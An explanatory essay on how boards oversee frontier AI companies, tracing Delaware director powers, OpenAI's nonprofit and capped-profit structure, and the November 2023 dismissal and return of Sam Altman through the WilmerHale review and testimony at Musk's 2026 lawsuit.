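# Board oversight of frontier AI companies since the 2023 OpenAI crisis, and the limits of self-governance

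## What is the board of an AI company supposed to do?

A frontier AI company, meaning one that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far, has a board of directors as other corporations do. The directors supervise the company and hold legal authority over it. Their role drew wide public attention on 17 November 2023, when the board of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within five days. Since then, people have argued about how far directors can prevent a company from training or releasing a dangerous model, and how much of that work falls to public authorities.

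In an ordinary company, shareholders put up the money and elect the directors. The directors set policy, appoint the chief executive and other officers to run the business from day to day, and oversee their work. *Functions And Powers Of Directors*, a chapter of a corporate law textbook, depicts this arrangement as a triangle with the shareholders at its base. OpenAI is a Delaware corporation, and the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter places the business and affairs of every such corporation under the direction of its board, unless the statute or the company's certificate of incorporation (its founding document) provides otherwise.

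Executives can also be directors, and the chief executive usually is one. An independent director is not an executive and has no material financial or personal tie to the company. Independence matters most when the board judges the chief executive, because an executive who votes is judging their own boss.

### Powers and information

The board's most direct power is to appoint and dismiss the chief executive. Shareholders can also force a change of chief executive, but more slowly. Those who hold a majority of the voting shares can normally remove directors, with or without cause, and elect others who will replace the chief executive. Directors who dismiss a chief executive against the shareholders' wishes may therefore lose their own seats.

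Directors also approve major decisions. The State of Delaware's public guide, *The Delaware Way*, explains that the board generally has the power and duty to make business decisions, and that some major transactions also need the stockholders' consent. Boards leave most matters to the executives and typically keep the budget, large investments and acquisitions for themselves. Directors mostly choose which decisions to keep. Delaware's general provisions on directors do not mention AI models, so a model's release goes to the board only if the directors, the company's own rules or some outside obligation require it.

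A board can delegate part of its work to a committee of directors. Under the Delaware Code, a committee may have a single member and may exercise nearly all of the full board's authority, though it cannot change the bylaws (the company's internal rules) or approve matters on which shareholders must vote. A safety committee can therefore make decisions that bind the company, but only if the board has given it that authority rather than a purely advisory role.

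Dismissing an executive takes a majority vote, but any director may individually inspect the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to the job. Delaware Business Court Insider's *Court of Chancery Reaffirms Directors' Broad Books-And-Records Inspection Rights* (2019) describes this right as broader than a stockholder's. In the 2019 case of *Schnatter v. Papa John's*, summarised in Duane Morris' *Director Access to Corporate Books and Records*, the Delaware Court of Chancery called these rights "virtually unfettered".

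In practice directors seldom learn things this way. Those who are not executives have other jobs, meet at intervals and read the papers that management has prepared. Helen Toner, an OpenAI director in 2023, was also director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and according to Fox Business' *Meet the OpenAI board members that ousted Sam Altman* she received no pay for her seat. Delaware law allows for this way of working by protecting directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and committees. H2O's *DGCL § 141(e) Reliance*, a page of an open legal casebook, explains that directors cannot be expected to verify every detail. The law firm Perkins Coie's *Public Company Handbook* adds that reliance must be "eyes open", which means weighing the competence of whoever supplies the information and then examining their work.

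Directors have a harder time staying informed at an AI developer than at most companies. Much of the evidence on whether a model is dangerous comes from tests that the company's own staff run, often on a model that nobody outside has used. Those staff report to executives, who report to the chief executive, who reports to the board. A right to inspect records is much less useful to a director who doesn't know that a test went badly than to one who already suspects a problem and knows which document to ask for.

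### To whom the directors answer

Companies can alter the triangle, and the leading AI developers have done so in different ways. One way is to issue classes of shares with unequal votes. If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, the founder can own a small part of the company and still choose the whole board. Delaware also allows a certificate of incorporation to give holders of a particular class the right to elect one or more directors, and only that class can then remove those directors without cause. These share classes can entrench a founder or give board seats to people with no financial interest in the company, depending on who holds the shares.

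Another device is a nonprofit parent, a charity that controls a business. The charity's directors owe their duty to its purpose and may not take a share of its earnings. Investors can fund the business and receive part of its profits. But a scholar of nonprofit accountability explained in The Conversation in February 2026 that investors typically get no seat on the charity's board and no vote on its members, because that would create a conflict of interest.

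A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit stated in its certificate. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires the company to report on its progress to shareholders at least every two years, but doesn't require it to publish the report. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. The Delaware Court of Chancery issued its first decision on public benefit corporations in 2026. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (2026), the court held that their directors cannot simply pursue the best value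 for shareholders. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, is a public benefit corporation. OpenAI's business became one in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit that controls the business appoints all its directors and can replace them at any time.

Each of these forms determines who chooses the directors and what they must consider, but not which safety questions they will see.

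### The safety decisions

Five kinds of decision are candidates for a board's attention at a frontier AI developer, and they follow roughly the life of a model.

The earliest decision the directors would consider is whether to start a large training run. The company then commits money and computing power to a model whose abilities it can only estimate, so the directors would ask whether safeguards will be ready by the time the model is.

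Once the model exists, the company has to decide whether its own staff may use it to write software or do further research. This decision is easy to overlook because customers don't see it, but the period before release can be long. Altman (2023) stated in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* that OpenAI spent more than six months evaluating, testing and improving GPT-4 after developing it and before releasing it to the public.

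Release is the decision people usually have in mind, and a company can release a model more or less openly. OpenAI offered its most capable models through its own services, which Altman testified let the company watch for misuse and act on it. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, gives up most of that control and cannot take the files back.

When something goes wrong, the company must decide whether to report it, to whom and how fast. This may be where executives' interests differ most from outsiders', because the report may describe the executives' own mistakes.

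The remaining decision is whether to change the safety framework, the developer's published policy on which safeguards each model capability requires and who decides. For instance, a framework might allow only vetted users to access a model that could give serious help with a cyberattack. If managers can loosen that rule just as a new model is about to trigger it, the board's approval of the release under the rule is worth little.

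Directors need not vote on all of these. Part-time directors who approved every internal use of every model would be running the company, and they would do it badly. A board can approve a matter itself, give it to a committee, or let management decide and require prompt notice. OpenAI's nonprofit board now has a Safety and Security Committee whose remit covers "model development and deployment," according to governing documents quoted by Not for Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring. Development is the broader part of that remit and the harder one to oversee. A release has a date and an announcement, but training and internal use go on continuously, so directors may have no natural moment to step in.

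### OpenAI's structure in 2023

Altman, Elon Musk and other technology investors and entrepreneurs founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. Its stated aim was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The founders pledged $1 billion. OpenAI said it received only about $130 million of that, according to *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say*, which The Economist published days after Altman's dismissal.

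Donations on that scale could not pay for the computing the work turned out to need. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which it called a "capped-profit" company (OpenAI, 2019). It capped returns to investors and employees, at 100 times the investment for first-round investors, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it at any one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, including decisions about payouts.

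The mission came first in law as well as in OpenAI's announcements. OpenAI's charter includes the line "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" (quoted in Confino 2023), and investors and employees signed agreements accepting that they could lose some or all of their stake because of this duty. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), written for a company linked to the for-profit arm, opens with a notice that "The Company may never make a profit". The charter also committed OpenAI to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The board was responsible for determining when OpenAI had reached AGI, which mattered commercially because Microsoft's licence covered only pre-AGI technology.

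Microsoft was by far OpenAI's most important investor. It invested $1 billion in 2019 and more in 2021, and announced a further multibillion-dollar investment in January 2023. WABE's *How OpenAI's origins explain the Sam Altman drama* put the commitment at $13 billion by the time of the dismissal. Microsoft received no board seat, and Altman told the Senate in June 2023 that it did not control OpenAI. That was legally correct, but in the same testimony he credited Microsoft with the capital and the supercomputers on which OpenAI's work depended, and a supplier of both has influence over a company even without a vote.

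*The Economist* described OpenAI's board as answerable only to itself, which is nearly true. The nonprofit had no shareholders, and its bylaws of January 2016 let a majority of the directors add or remove directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could, however, enforce the charity's purpose on the public's behalf, as noted in *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from legal scholars, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees who opposed the later restructuring. The attorneys general could not appoint a director, and legal action by a state is a slow way to correct a board.

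The board grew from three members in 2016 to eight in March 2019, including the investor Reid Hoffman and Holden Karnofsky, who ran the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. OpenAI announced the appointments of Will Hurd, a former congressman, in May 2021 (OpenAI, 2021) and Toner in September (OpenAI, 2021). By November 2023 the board was down to six directors.

Three of the directors, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, were co-founders who worked at the company. Brockman was its president and chaired the board, and Sutskever was its chief scientist. Brockman had a great deal of money at stake. Testifying in 2026 in a lawsuit Musk had brought, he agreed that his holding in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reported. He also disclosed stakes in two startups Altman had backed and a percentage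 of Altman's family fund, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman*. He made these disclosures in 2026, and his interests in 2023 may have been smaller.

The other three, Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley, were neither employees nor paid directors, and Altman had testified that independent directors held no equity. D'Angelo, a co-founder of the question-and-answer site Quora, was building an AI chat platform called Poe. Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* describes this as a significant conflict of interest, and on a strict reading of "independent" his status is doubtful. McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, sat on the board of the British arm of Effective Ventures, a charity in the effective altruism movement, whose followers try to work out where money and effort do the most good. A post on the movement's forum,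 *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI*, listed both her and Toner as associated with the movement. Toner had earlier worked at Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky's organisation. These intellectual and social ties gave neither woman a financial reason to favour OpenAI's management or its investors.

Altman also assured senators in written testimony in June 2023 that the board "remains majority independent". Independent directors then outnumbered executives four to three. Hurd resigned on 13 July to concentrate on his presidential campaign, and his seat was still empty in November. That left three executives and three outsiders, and because the bylaws required a majority, the outsiders could no longer remove anyone unless an executive voted with them. On 17 November, Sutskever voted with them to remove Altman.

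## What happened when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive?

Sutskever had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year. In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he testified that removal had not seemed feasible until several directors left and the majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo held four of the board's six votes. They believed that Altman had misled them and resisted their oversight. Altman denied at trial that he was dishonest.

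### From Friday to Tuesday

On Thursday evening, 16 November, the four directors told Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, that she would take over as interim chief executive the next day. They did not consult Microsoft. Murati called Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman. These details come from court filings that GeekWire, a technology news site, reviewed before the trial. Musk's lawyers chose the exhibits to support his case, so they are a partial record, but dated emails and texts are still better evidence than what people remembered years later.

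The directors told Altman of their decision at noon on Friday, Pacific time, and published it at once. In the announcement (OpenAI, 2023), they wrote that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board in its responsibilities, but they gave no example. They also removed Brockman as chair, expecting him to stay on as an employee. Brockman resigned within hours, as did Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and a handful of other researchers.

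According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that the board soon heard from others that Altman and Brockman were calling employees and telling them "There's been an evil coup". OpenAI's remaining executives met the directors and warned them that the company and its mission would be destroyed if Altman did not return. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) summarised an interview that December in which Toner defended this position. She thought that even OpenAI's collapse might help AGI to benefit humanity.

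Microsoft was meanwhile preparing for OpenAI to break up. On Saturday evening, Nadella sent Altman a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, describing a new subsidiary whose papers would be ready to file on Monday morning. Nadella later confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had estimated that absorbing OpenAI's team would cost roughly $25 billion, enough to match employees' pay and the shares they had been promised. Atkins (2026) reported a higher figure from Nadella's trial testimony, up to $29 billion, in *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*.

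According to Sutskever's deposition, the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, which former OpenAI leaders had founded. He testified that on Saturday or Sunday, Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know which side had approached the other. He said the directors then held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The Anthropic side was excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost immediately. Sutskever opposed the merger but recalled that the other directors were much more open to it, especially Toner. He did not know what the obstacles were. Microsoft's consent may have been one, because a 2019 internal OpenAI memo described by GeekWire gave Microsoft approval rights over major decisions, including any merger.

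Fortune (2023) reported that by Sunday Altman was back at OpenAI's headquarters and Murati was trying to rehire him, but the directors refused to take him back. That night they replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. Nadella then announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft "together with colleagues" to lead a new AI research team (*A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*, 2023).

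An employees' letter to the board began to circulate on Monday. The signatories told the directors that they were "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and called on all of them to resign and reinstate Altman. Otherwise, they wrote, they "may choose to resign" and join the new Microsoft subsidiary, as quoted in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. About 500 people had signed by an early count. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to people with direct knowledge cited by the Financial Times in a report that The Irish Times carried as *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The Associated Press saw a copy but could not confirm that every signature came from an employee (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). Murati signed, as did Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier. He later testified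 that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

By Tuesday the two sides were negotiating over a new board. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* lists the candidates Altman discussed by text message with Nadella, Smith and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. The title is what Scott wrote about Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. Nadella testified that he objected to her and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board the following March.

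Altman eventually proposed a board of three. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, would join, and D'Angelo would stay. Altman would return as chief executive without a board seat. Smith thought Summers "too risky". Altman said he would accept Summers to save the company, and asked whether Microsoft could accept the arrangement. OpenAI announced the deal late that night, 21 November, when it was already the 22nd on the US east coast.

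Altman formally resumed his post on 29 November. In messages to staff that OpenAI published that day, he and Taylor said that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever had left the board. In return for their resignations, the outgoing directors got an agreement that Altman and Brockman would stay off the new board, that one of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal would remain, and that there would be an independent review. Altman returned to the board less than four months after leaving it.

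### Why the directors gave way

The directors still had the legal power to keep Altman out on the day they agreed to take him back. With Altman and Brockman gone, the board had four members, and Sutskever's change of mind left it three to one against reinstatement. Venture capital investors were exploring court action to force the directors to change course. One fund investor told the Financial Times that a suit could come within a day but did not specify what form it would take. According to Toner, one of OpenAI's lawyers told her that she would breach her fiduciary duties, her legal obligations as a director, if she did not resign immediately. She called this an intimidation tactic and stayed. The old board appointed the new one, as Taylor testified in 2026, so the directors reversed the decision themselves, under pressure from outside the formal rules.

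Most of that pressure came from the staff. A company can replace one researcher who resigns over a decision, but it can hardly replace 700 at once, and each of them risks less by leaving if the rest of the team is leaving too. Nobody knows how many of the people who signed the letter would have left. It said only that they "may choose to resign", and some probably signed because everyone around them had. The directors were at first prepared to see whether staff would follow through, according to a person with direct knowledge of the negotiations. Altman later told staff that OpenAI had not lost a single employee, which is true only if one leaves out Pachocki and others who resigned and came back. Those few resignations are the best evidence that the threat was serious, since these people left before there was any public job offer.

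Money may have strengthened the staff's resolve. The dismissal coincided with a tender offer to employees, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, a news report on the 2026 trial. In a tender offer, investors buy shares from existing holders at a set price, which can be a rare chance for employees of a private company to sell. Investors would have had little reason to buy if OpenAI was collapsing, so employees who wanted to sell had a reason to want the crisis over quickly, which by Monday meant Altman's return.

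That reasoning is plausible, but it rests on the timing of the sale, not on any signatory's account of why they signed. Sutskever, who held shares himself, testified that he was not worried about losing them. Microsoft had also estimated the cost of compensating employees for the shares they stood to lose. If employees knew this, the failure of the sale would have mattered less to them. The 747 signatories may instead have acted out of loyalty to Altman or anger at how the directors had behaved.

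The evidence is much better for the effect of Microsoft's job offer, because Toner, one of the directors, described it under oath. She testified that the offer "changed the calculus" on how the directors could best pursue the nonprofit's mission, as quoted by Luciano-Adams (2026) in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*. She said it made the staff's threat to leave far more credible and gave Altman more leverage.

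Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff also weakened Toner's argument that the company's destruction could serve the mission. If the staff had scattered, the work would at least have slowed, but the offer would have let them continue it together at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board would supervise them. This is probably what Toner meant by a changed calculus, though she did not spell it out in the testimony quoted.

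Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing, and the directors may have feared losing it, but this is an inference. Toner's quoted testimony concerned the job offer, and Nadella said publicly throughout that Microsoft remained committed to the partnership. He also denied demanding Altman's reinstatement. He had no need to make threats, however. On the day of the dismissal, he announced that Microsoft had "full access to everything we need" under its agreement with OpenAI, so Microsoft could survive a collapse of OpenAI much better than OpenAI could survive a break with Microsoft. The documented texts about board candidates show that Altman checked the new board with his largest investor before agreeing to it. Their effect is less certain. Nadella testified that Altman had started those discussions and that the board could have ignored his suggestions.

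The directors had almost nobody to speak up for them. They had given Murati less than a day's notice and Microsoft's leaders a few minutes', and within two days Murati was working against them. They had published one sentence of criticism of Altman, without supporting evidence. Nadella said he never got a specific explanation beyond that sentence, and Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports that he guessed jealousy had played a part. Sutskever had expected employees not to "feel strongly either way". He later said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

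The short notice and the lack of reasons are well documented, but whether better preparation would have saved the decision is a guess. The directors also had a motive for secrecy. Sutskever had kept his written complaints from Altman because he believed Altman would "find a way to make" the directors' discussions "disappear". Any ally they approached beforehand might have warned him. That risk explains their silence before Friday noon much better than their silence afterwards, when Altman already knew and employees were deciding whom to believe. By then the directors could have published at least a few examples to support their decision, although doing so might have exposed the colleagues who had supplied them.

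### The WilmerHale review

The review that was part of the settlement began in December. Taylor and Summers formed a special committee of the board and interviewed several law firms. On 8 December they hired WilmerHale to examine Altman's dismissal and the removal of Altman and Brockman from the board. The firm looked at the complaints the old directors had received and at further management and governance issues it found. It conducted "dozens of interviews", with no exact number published, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents.

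On 8 March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings. WilmerHale found that the old board had dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and customers. It found that the board had acted within its "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The directors had believed that removing him would ease internal management problems, and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. WilmerHale criticised them for acting on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

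In that last finding, WilmerHale addressed only whether the board was obliged to dismiss Altman, and a board can have good grounds to dismiss a chief executive without being obliged to do so. The firm also concluded that the statement of 17 November "accurately recounted" the old board's decision and rationales. This means the directors gave their real reason, but the published summary doesn't establish whether Altman had lacked candour, as they claimed.

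The full report might have settled the point, but OpenAI did not publish it, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted. Outsiders cannot see which incidents WilmerHale examined or how it weighed them. The reviewers, Taylor and Summers, got their seats through the deal that brought Altman back, and Altman had proposed both of them. A finding that he had to leave would have undone that deal. None of this is evidence that they shaped the result, and Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt their independence. But their ties to the deal made it more important to publish the report.

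The new board treated the matter as closed. It declared its "full confidence" in Altman and Brockman, returned Altman to the board and elected three new directors, including Desmond-Hellmann. Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith and that the cause of the dismissal was "simply a breakdown in trust".

Toner and McCauley agreed that trust had broken down, but they did not see this as a simple matter, because they had been overseeing the company mainly through what its chief executive told them. After stepping down, Toner wrote that the decision "was about the board's ability to effectively supervise the company" and that the directors had not wanted to slow OpenAI's work. McCauley went further in her 2026 testimony, saying that the directors could not rely on the information they received to make informed decisions and that their main way of overseeing the for-profit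 business was therefore in question.

On that account, WilmerHale's distinction between trust and safety is less reassuring than the new board made it sound. When they voted, the directors may have had no particular dangerous product in mind but still have concluded that they would not hear about one in time. WilmerHale's criticisms of the old board's procedure agree with Sutskever's own description of a rushed process, and they are valid whether or not the directors were right about Altman.

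### Musk's lawsuit

Most of these people testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit. He sued in 2024, claiming that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had betrayed the charitable purpose for which he had given about $38 million, and that Microsoft had helped them. His lawyers used the dismissal as evidence that OpenAI's directors had noticed deceptive conduct. OpenAI answered that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, and that Musk was trying to harm a competitor of his own AI company.

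At the three-week trial in Oakland, California, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, was the only governance specialist to assess the dismissal. He testified for Musk, whose lawyers were paying him $1,500 an hour. He said that a nonprofit's board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing its mission, and that a board should not accept incomplete or unreliable information from its chief executive. Because he assumed that the facts were as Musk's lawyers described them, his testimony supports the general principle that the directors relied on but cannot show that Altman had done what they believed.

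On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for about two hours, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their finding was advisory, but OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted it and dismissed the claims the same day. Because the case ended on timing, no court ruled on whether Altman had misled the directors or whether they were justified in dismissing him.

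Musk said he would appeal, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). Even if he won a new trial, the claims would concern the use of a charity's assets, and a court could decide them without judging the board's vote of 17 November.

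## What did the directors know, and how did they learn it?

Most of the people who would know whether Altman misled OpenAI's directors testified at the 2026 trial. They said that for years the outside directors relied on what Altman chose to tell them. By autumn 2023, two of his senior executives, Murati and Sutskever, were also giving the directors evidence about him without his knowledge.

Every witness had something at stake. Toner and McCauley were defending a decision that had lost them their board seats. Murati now runs her own AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. Sutskever also has his own AI company, but he still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he gave his deposition, so damaging Altman could have cost him money.

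Altman rejected the witnesses' picture of him, telling the court that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", according to Ortutay and O'Brien. Gold and Delouya (2026), in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*, reported that when Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, confronted him with former directors' accusations of dishonesty, Altman mostly asked Molo to point him to specific testimony or said he was not aware of the accusations. This may be a sensible way to handle a hostile lawyer, but it leaves most of the claims without a detailed reply.

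### ChatGPT and the Startup Fund

In May 2024, Toner said on The TED AI Show podcast that the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and learned of it on Twitter. She repeated this under oath in 2026. She said she was not surprised, because "I was used to the board not being very informed about things", according to The Verge's live coverage of the trial (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). She came to believe that Altman was not motivated to help the board oversee the company.

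Shivon Zilis, a director from 2020 to 2023, gave similar evidence. She testified that the "entire board" had voiced "extreme concern" about the lack of communication, and that this was the first concern about Altman she raised inside OpenAI. There is reason to treat her evidence with some caution, because she is the mother of four of Musk's children and his lawyers represented her. Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, mocked her for recalling messages at trial that she had not recalled in her deposition. However, Zilis sent Altman a warm message after his dismissal, which doesn't suggest a long-standing grudge.

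The three directors who worked at OpenAI can hardly have learned about its new product from Twitter, so "entire board" can't be quite right, and the complaint applies only to the outside directors.

Two of those directors have now sworn that they had no notice of ChatGPT's release. OpenAI did not respond when Fortune asked about Toner's account (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). The lack of notice therefore looks well established, but its importance is less clear. OpenAI's staff reportedly thought of ChatGPT as a "low-key research preview", and outside developers had been able to use its underlying model, GPT-3.5, since March 2022. Altman may not have told the board because he thought the release was minor.

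That defence makes deliberate concealment less likely, but it does little to show that the board was adequately informed. If directors hear only about the launches that management considers important, they will miss the ones that management misjudges, and ChatGPT became one of the most consequential products in the industry. Altman's silence was serious if the directors had asked to be told about coming products, but they share the blame if they never asked.

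Toner also said in the same interview that Altman hadn't told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, although he constantly presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an excerpt from a book by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who drew on insiders' accounts. According to that summary, the fund held $175 million, and the directors were surprised to learn that Altman owned it personally, which meant OpenAI's investors would see none of its profits.

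Altman replied that he did not benefit from the fund. If true, that answers the suspicion that he was enriching himself, but it doesn't explain why the directors didn't know he owned it. Directors would want to know about the ownership even if the owner earns nothing from it, because the owner of a fund may influence which companies it backs, and OpenAI may later do business with those companies. Nobody has shown that Altman hid the arrangement on purpose. He may have regarded his ownership as a legal formality.

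Zilis's testimony about another company helps explain why such interests worried directors. OpenAI was considering a deal with Helion, a nuclear energy company in which both Altman and Brockman had invested. The deal troubled Zilis because Helion had no product yet and she could not see why OpenAI would place a major bet on it.

Accounts differ on how much the Startup Fund contributed to the dismissal. According to Field and Lopatto's (2026) summary of the testimony, in another part of The Verge's live coverage, Altman's lack of candour about the fund was the primary reason. Toner's own words, as quoted by Ortutay and O'Brien, deserve more weight than a summary typed during the hearing. She described "a pattern of behavior" and said there was "no one single cause".

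### The safety reviews

The most serious claims concern the deployment safety board, a panel that OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft to review new models and features before release. This panel was separate from the board of directors. The directors could point to no other regular check on releases, so they needed to know what the panel had approved.

According to Hagey, Altman told the directors in winter 2022 that the panel had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Mint's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Come Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* reports that Toner and McCauley testified that Altman told them a new model had cleared its safety review when it had not. They may have meant the same episode or a later one.

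This should be the easiest claim about Altman to check. The panel approved either three enhancements or one, and the minutes of the board meeting may record what Altman told the directors. Even if the minutes record a false statement, they might not show whether he knew it was false, since he could have misspoken or repeated a mistake by his staff. His general denial at trial doesn't address these possibilities. WilmerHale may have seen the relevant records, but its full report remains unpublished. Zilis testified that this troubled her more than anything else about the episode, because she thought the firm had not told the public what really happened.

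Hagey also reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval, and that Altman failed to tell the directors. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the deployment in India among the red flags that led to Altman's dismissal. Microsoft was apparently the first to breach procedure. The complaint against Altman is that he let the directors go on believing in a safeguard that Microsoft had bypassed. That complaint holds only if he knew about the test in time to tell them, and the public accounts don't establish when he found out.

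Some reports of the trial seem to confuse the India test with a later dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a successor to GPT-4. In one version of McCauley's testimony, Altman wrongly claimed that OpenAI's legal department had excused GPT-4 Turbo from review before a launch in India. Murati described the Turbo dispute without mentioning a launch in India. There may have been two incidents in India, but it is more likely that a reporter merged the two stories.

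Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had decided a new model did not need to go before the panel. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* cites The New Yorker in identifying the model as GPT-4 Turbo. Murati checked with Jason Kwon, the head of the legal department. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat of Perjury* that when a lawyer asked Murati whether Altman had told her the truth, she answered "no".

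Murati's account is better evidence than most of the other claims because she heard Altman's statement herself and then checked it with Kwon, whom he had cited. Still, her answer proves only that she believed the statement was false. Altman may have misunderstood Kwon, or Kwon may have given two people different impressions. It is also unclear whether GPT-4 Turbo skipped the review. Musk's lawyers argued that Altman released it without one. Their governance expert, Schizer, assumed they were right and testified that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, according to The Mendocino Voice.

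Toner's broadest claim was that Altman had, "on multiple occasions", given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. As a result, she said, the directors had almost no way of knowing how well those processes worked. The three enhancements may be one of those occasions. She said in the interview that she couldn't share all her examples. Outsiders therefore cannot check how many there were, and Altman cannot easily answer charges she hasn't specified.

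Even accurate reports could not have told the directors for certain whether a model was safe. In her deposition, Toner compared making AI models to alchemy rather than chemistry, because there is no clear-cut way to test their safety. She said the review panel's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. The panel's approval of a model would still have given directors only modest grounds for confidence. They would have learned more from hearing when the panel disagreed or when someone bypassed it, which Altman allegedly failed to report.

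### The argument over Toner's paper

The directors could check one of Altman's alleged falsehoods themselves. In October 2023, Toner co-published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's, and Altman was angry. According to the trial testimony, he told Sutskever that another director had suggested Toner should resign, but that director said she had never suggested it. She was apparently McCauley, the only other woman on the board by then.

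Toner said that Altman was lying to other directors to push her out. But Sutskever also objected to her paper. He testified that he found its publication "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and that at one point he had supported asking her to leave, which he and Altman had discussed. Several people may therefore have been talking about Toner's future at once, which makes a misunderstanding easier to imagine but doesn't explain how Altman came to attribute the suggestion that she leave to a director who denied making it.

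The directors could confirm what Altman had said just by talking to each other, but to find out whether what he said about a safety review was true, they would have had to ask someone who worked for him.

### Murati's screenshots and Sutskever's memo

Toner testified that the dismissal began with a conversation in which Sutskever told her of serious concerns about Altman. Sutskever then spoke with all three independent directors. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots to support his claims, and Sutskever responded with a 52-page memo.

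Sutskever wrote on the first page of his memo about Altman that Altman exhibited "a consistent pattern of lying", undermined his executives and set them against one another. When Molo, one of Musk's lawyers, asked Sutskever in his deposition what action he had thought appropriate, he answered "Termination." Most, and perhaps all, of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. Sutskever also sent the board a memo criticising Brockman, which Musk's lawyers had not yet obtained when they questioned him.

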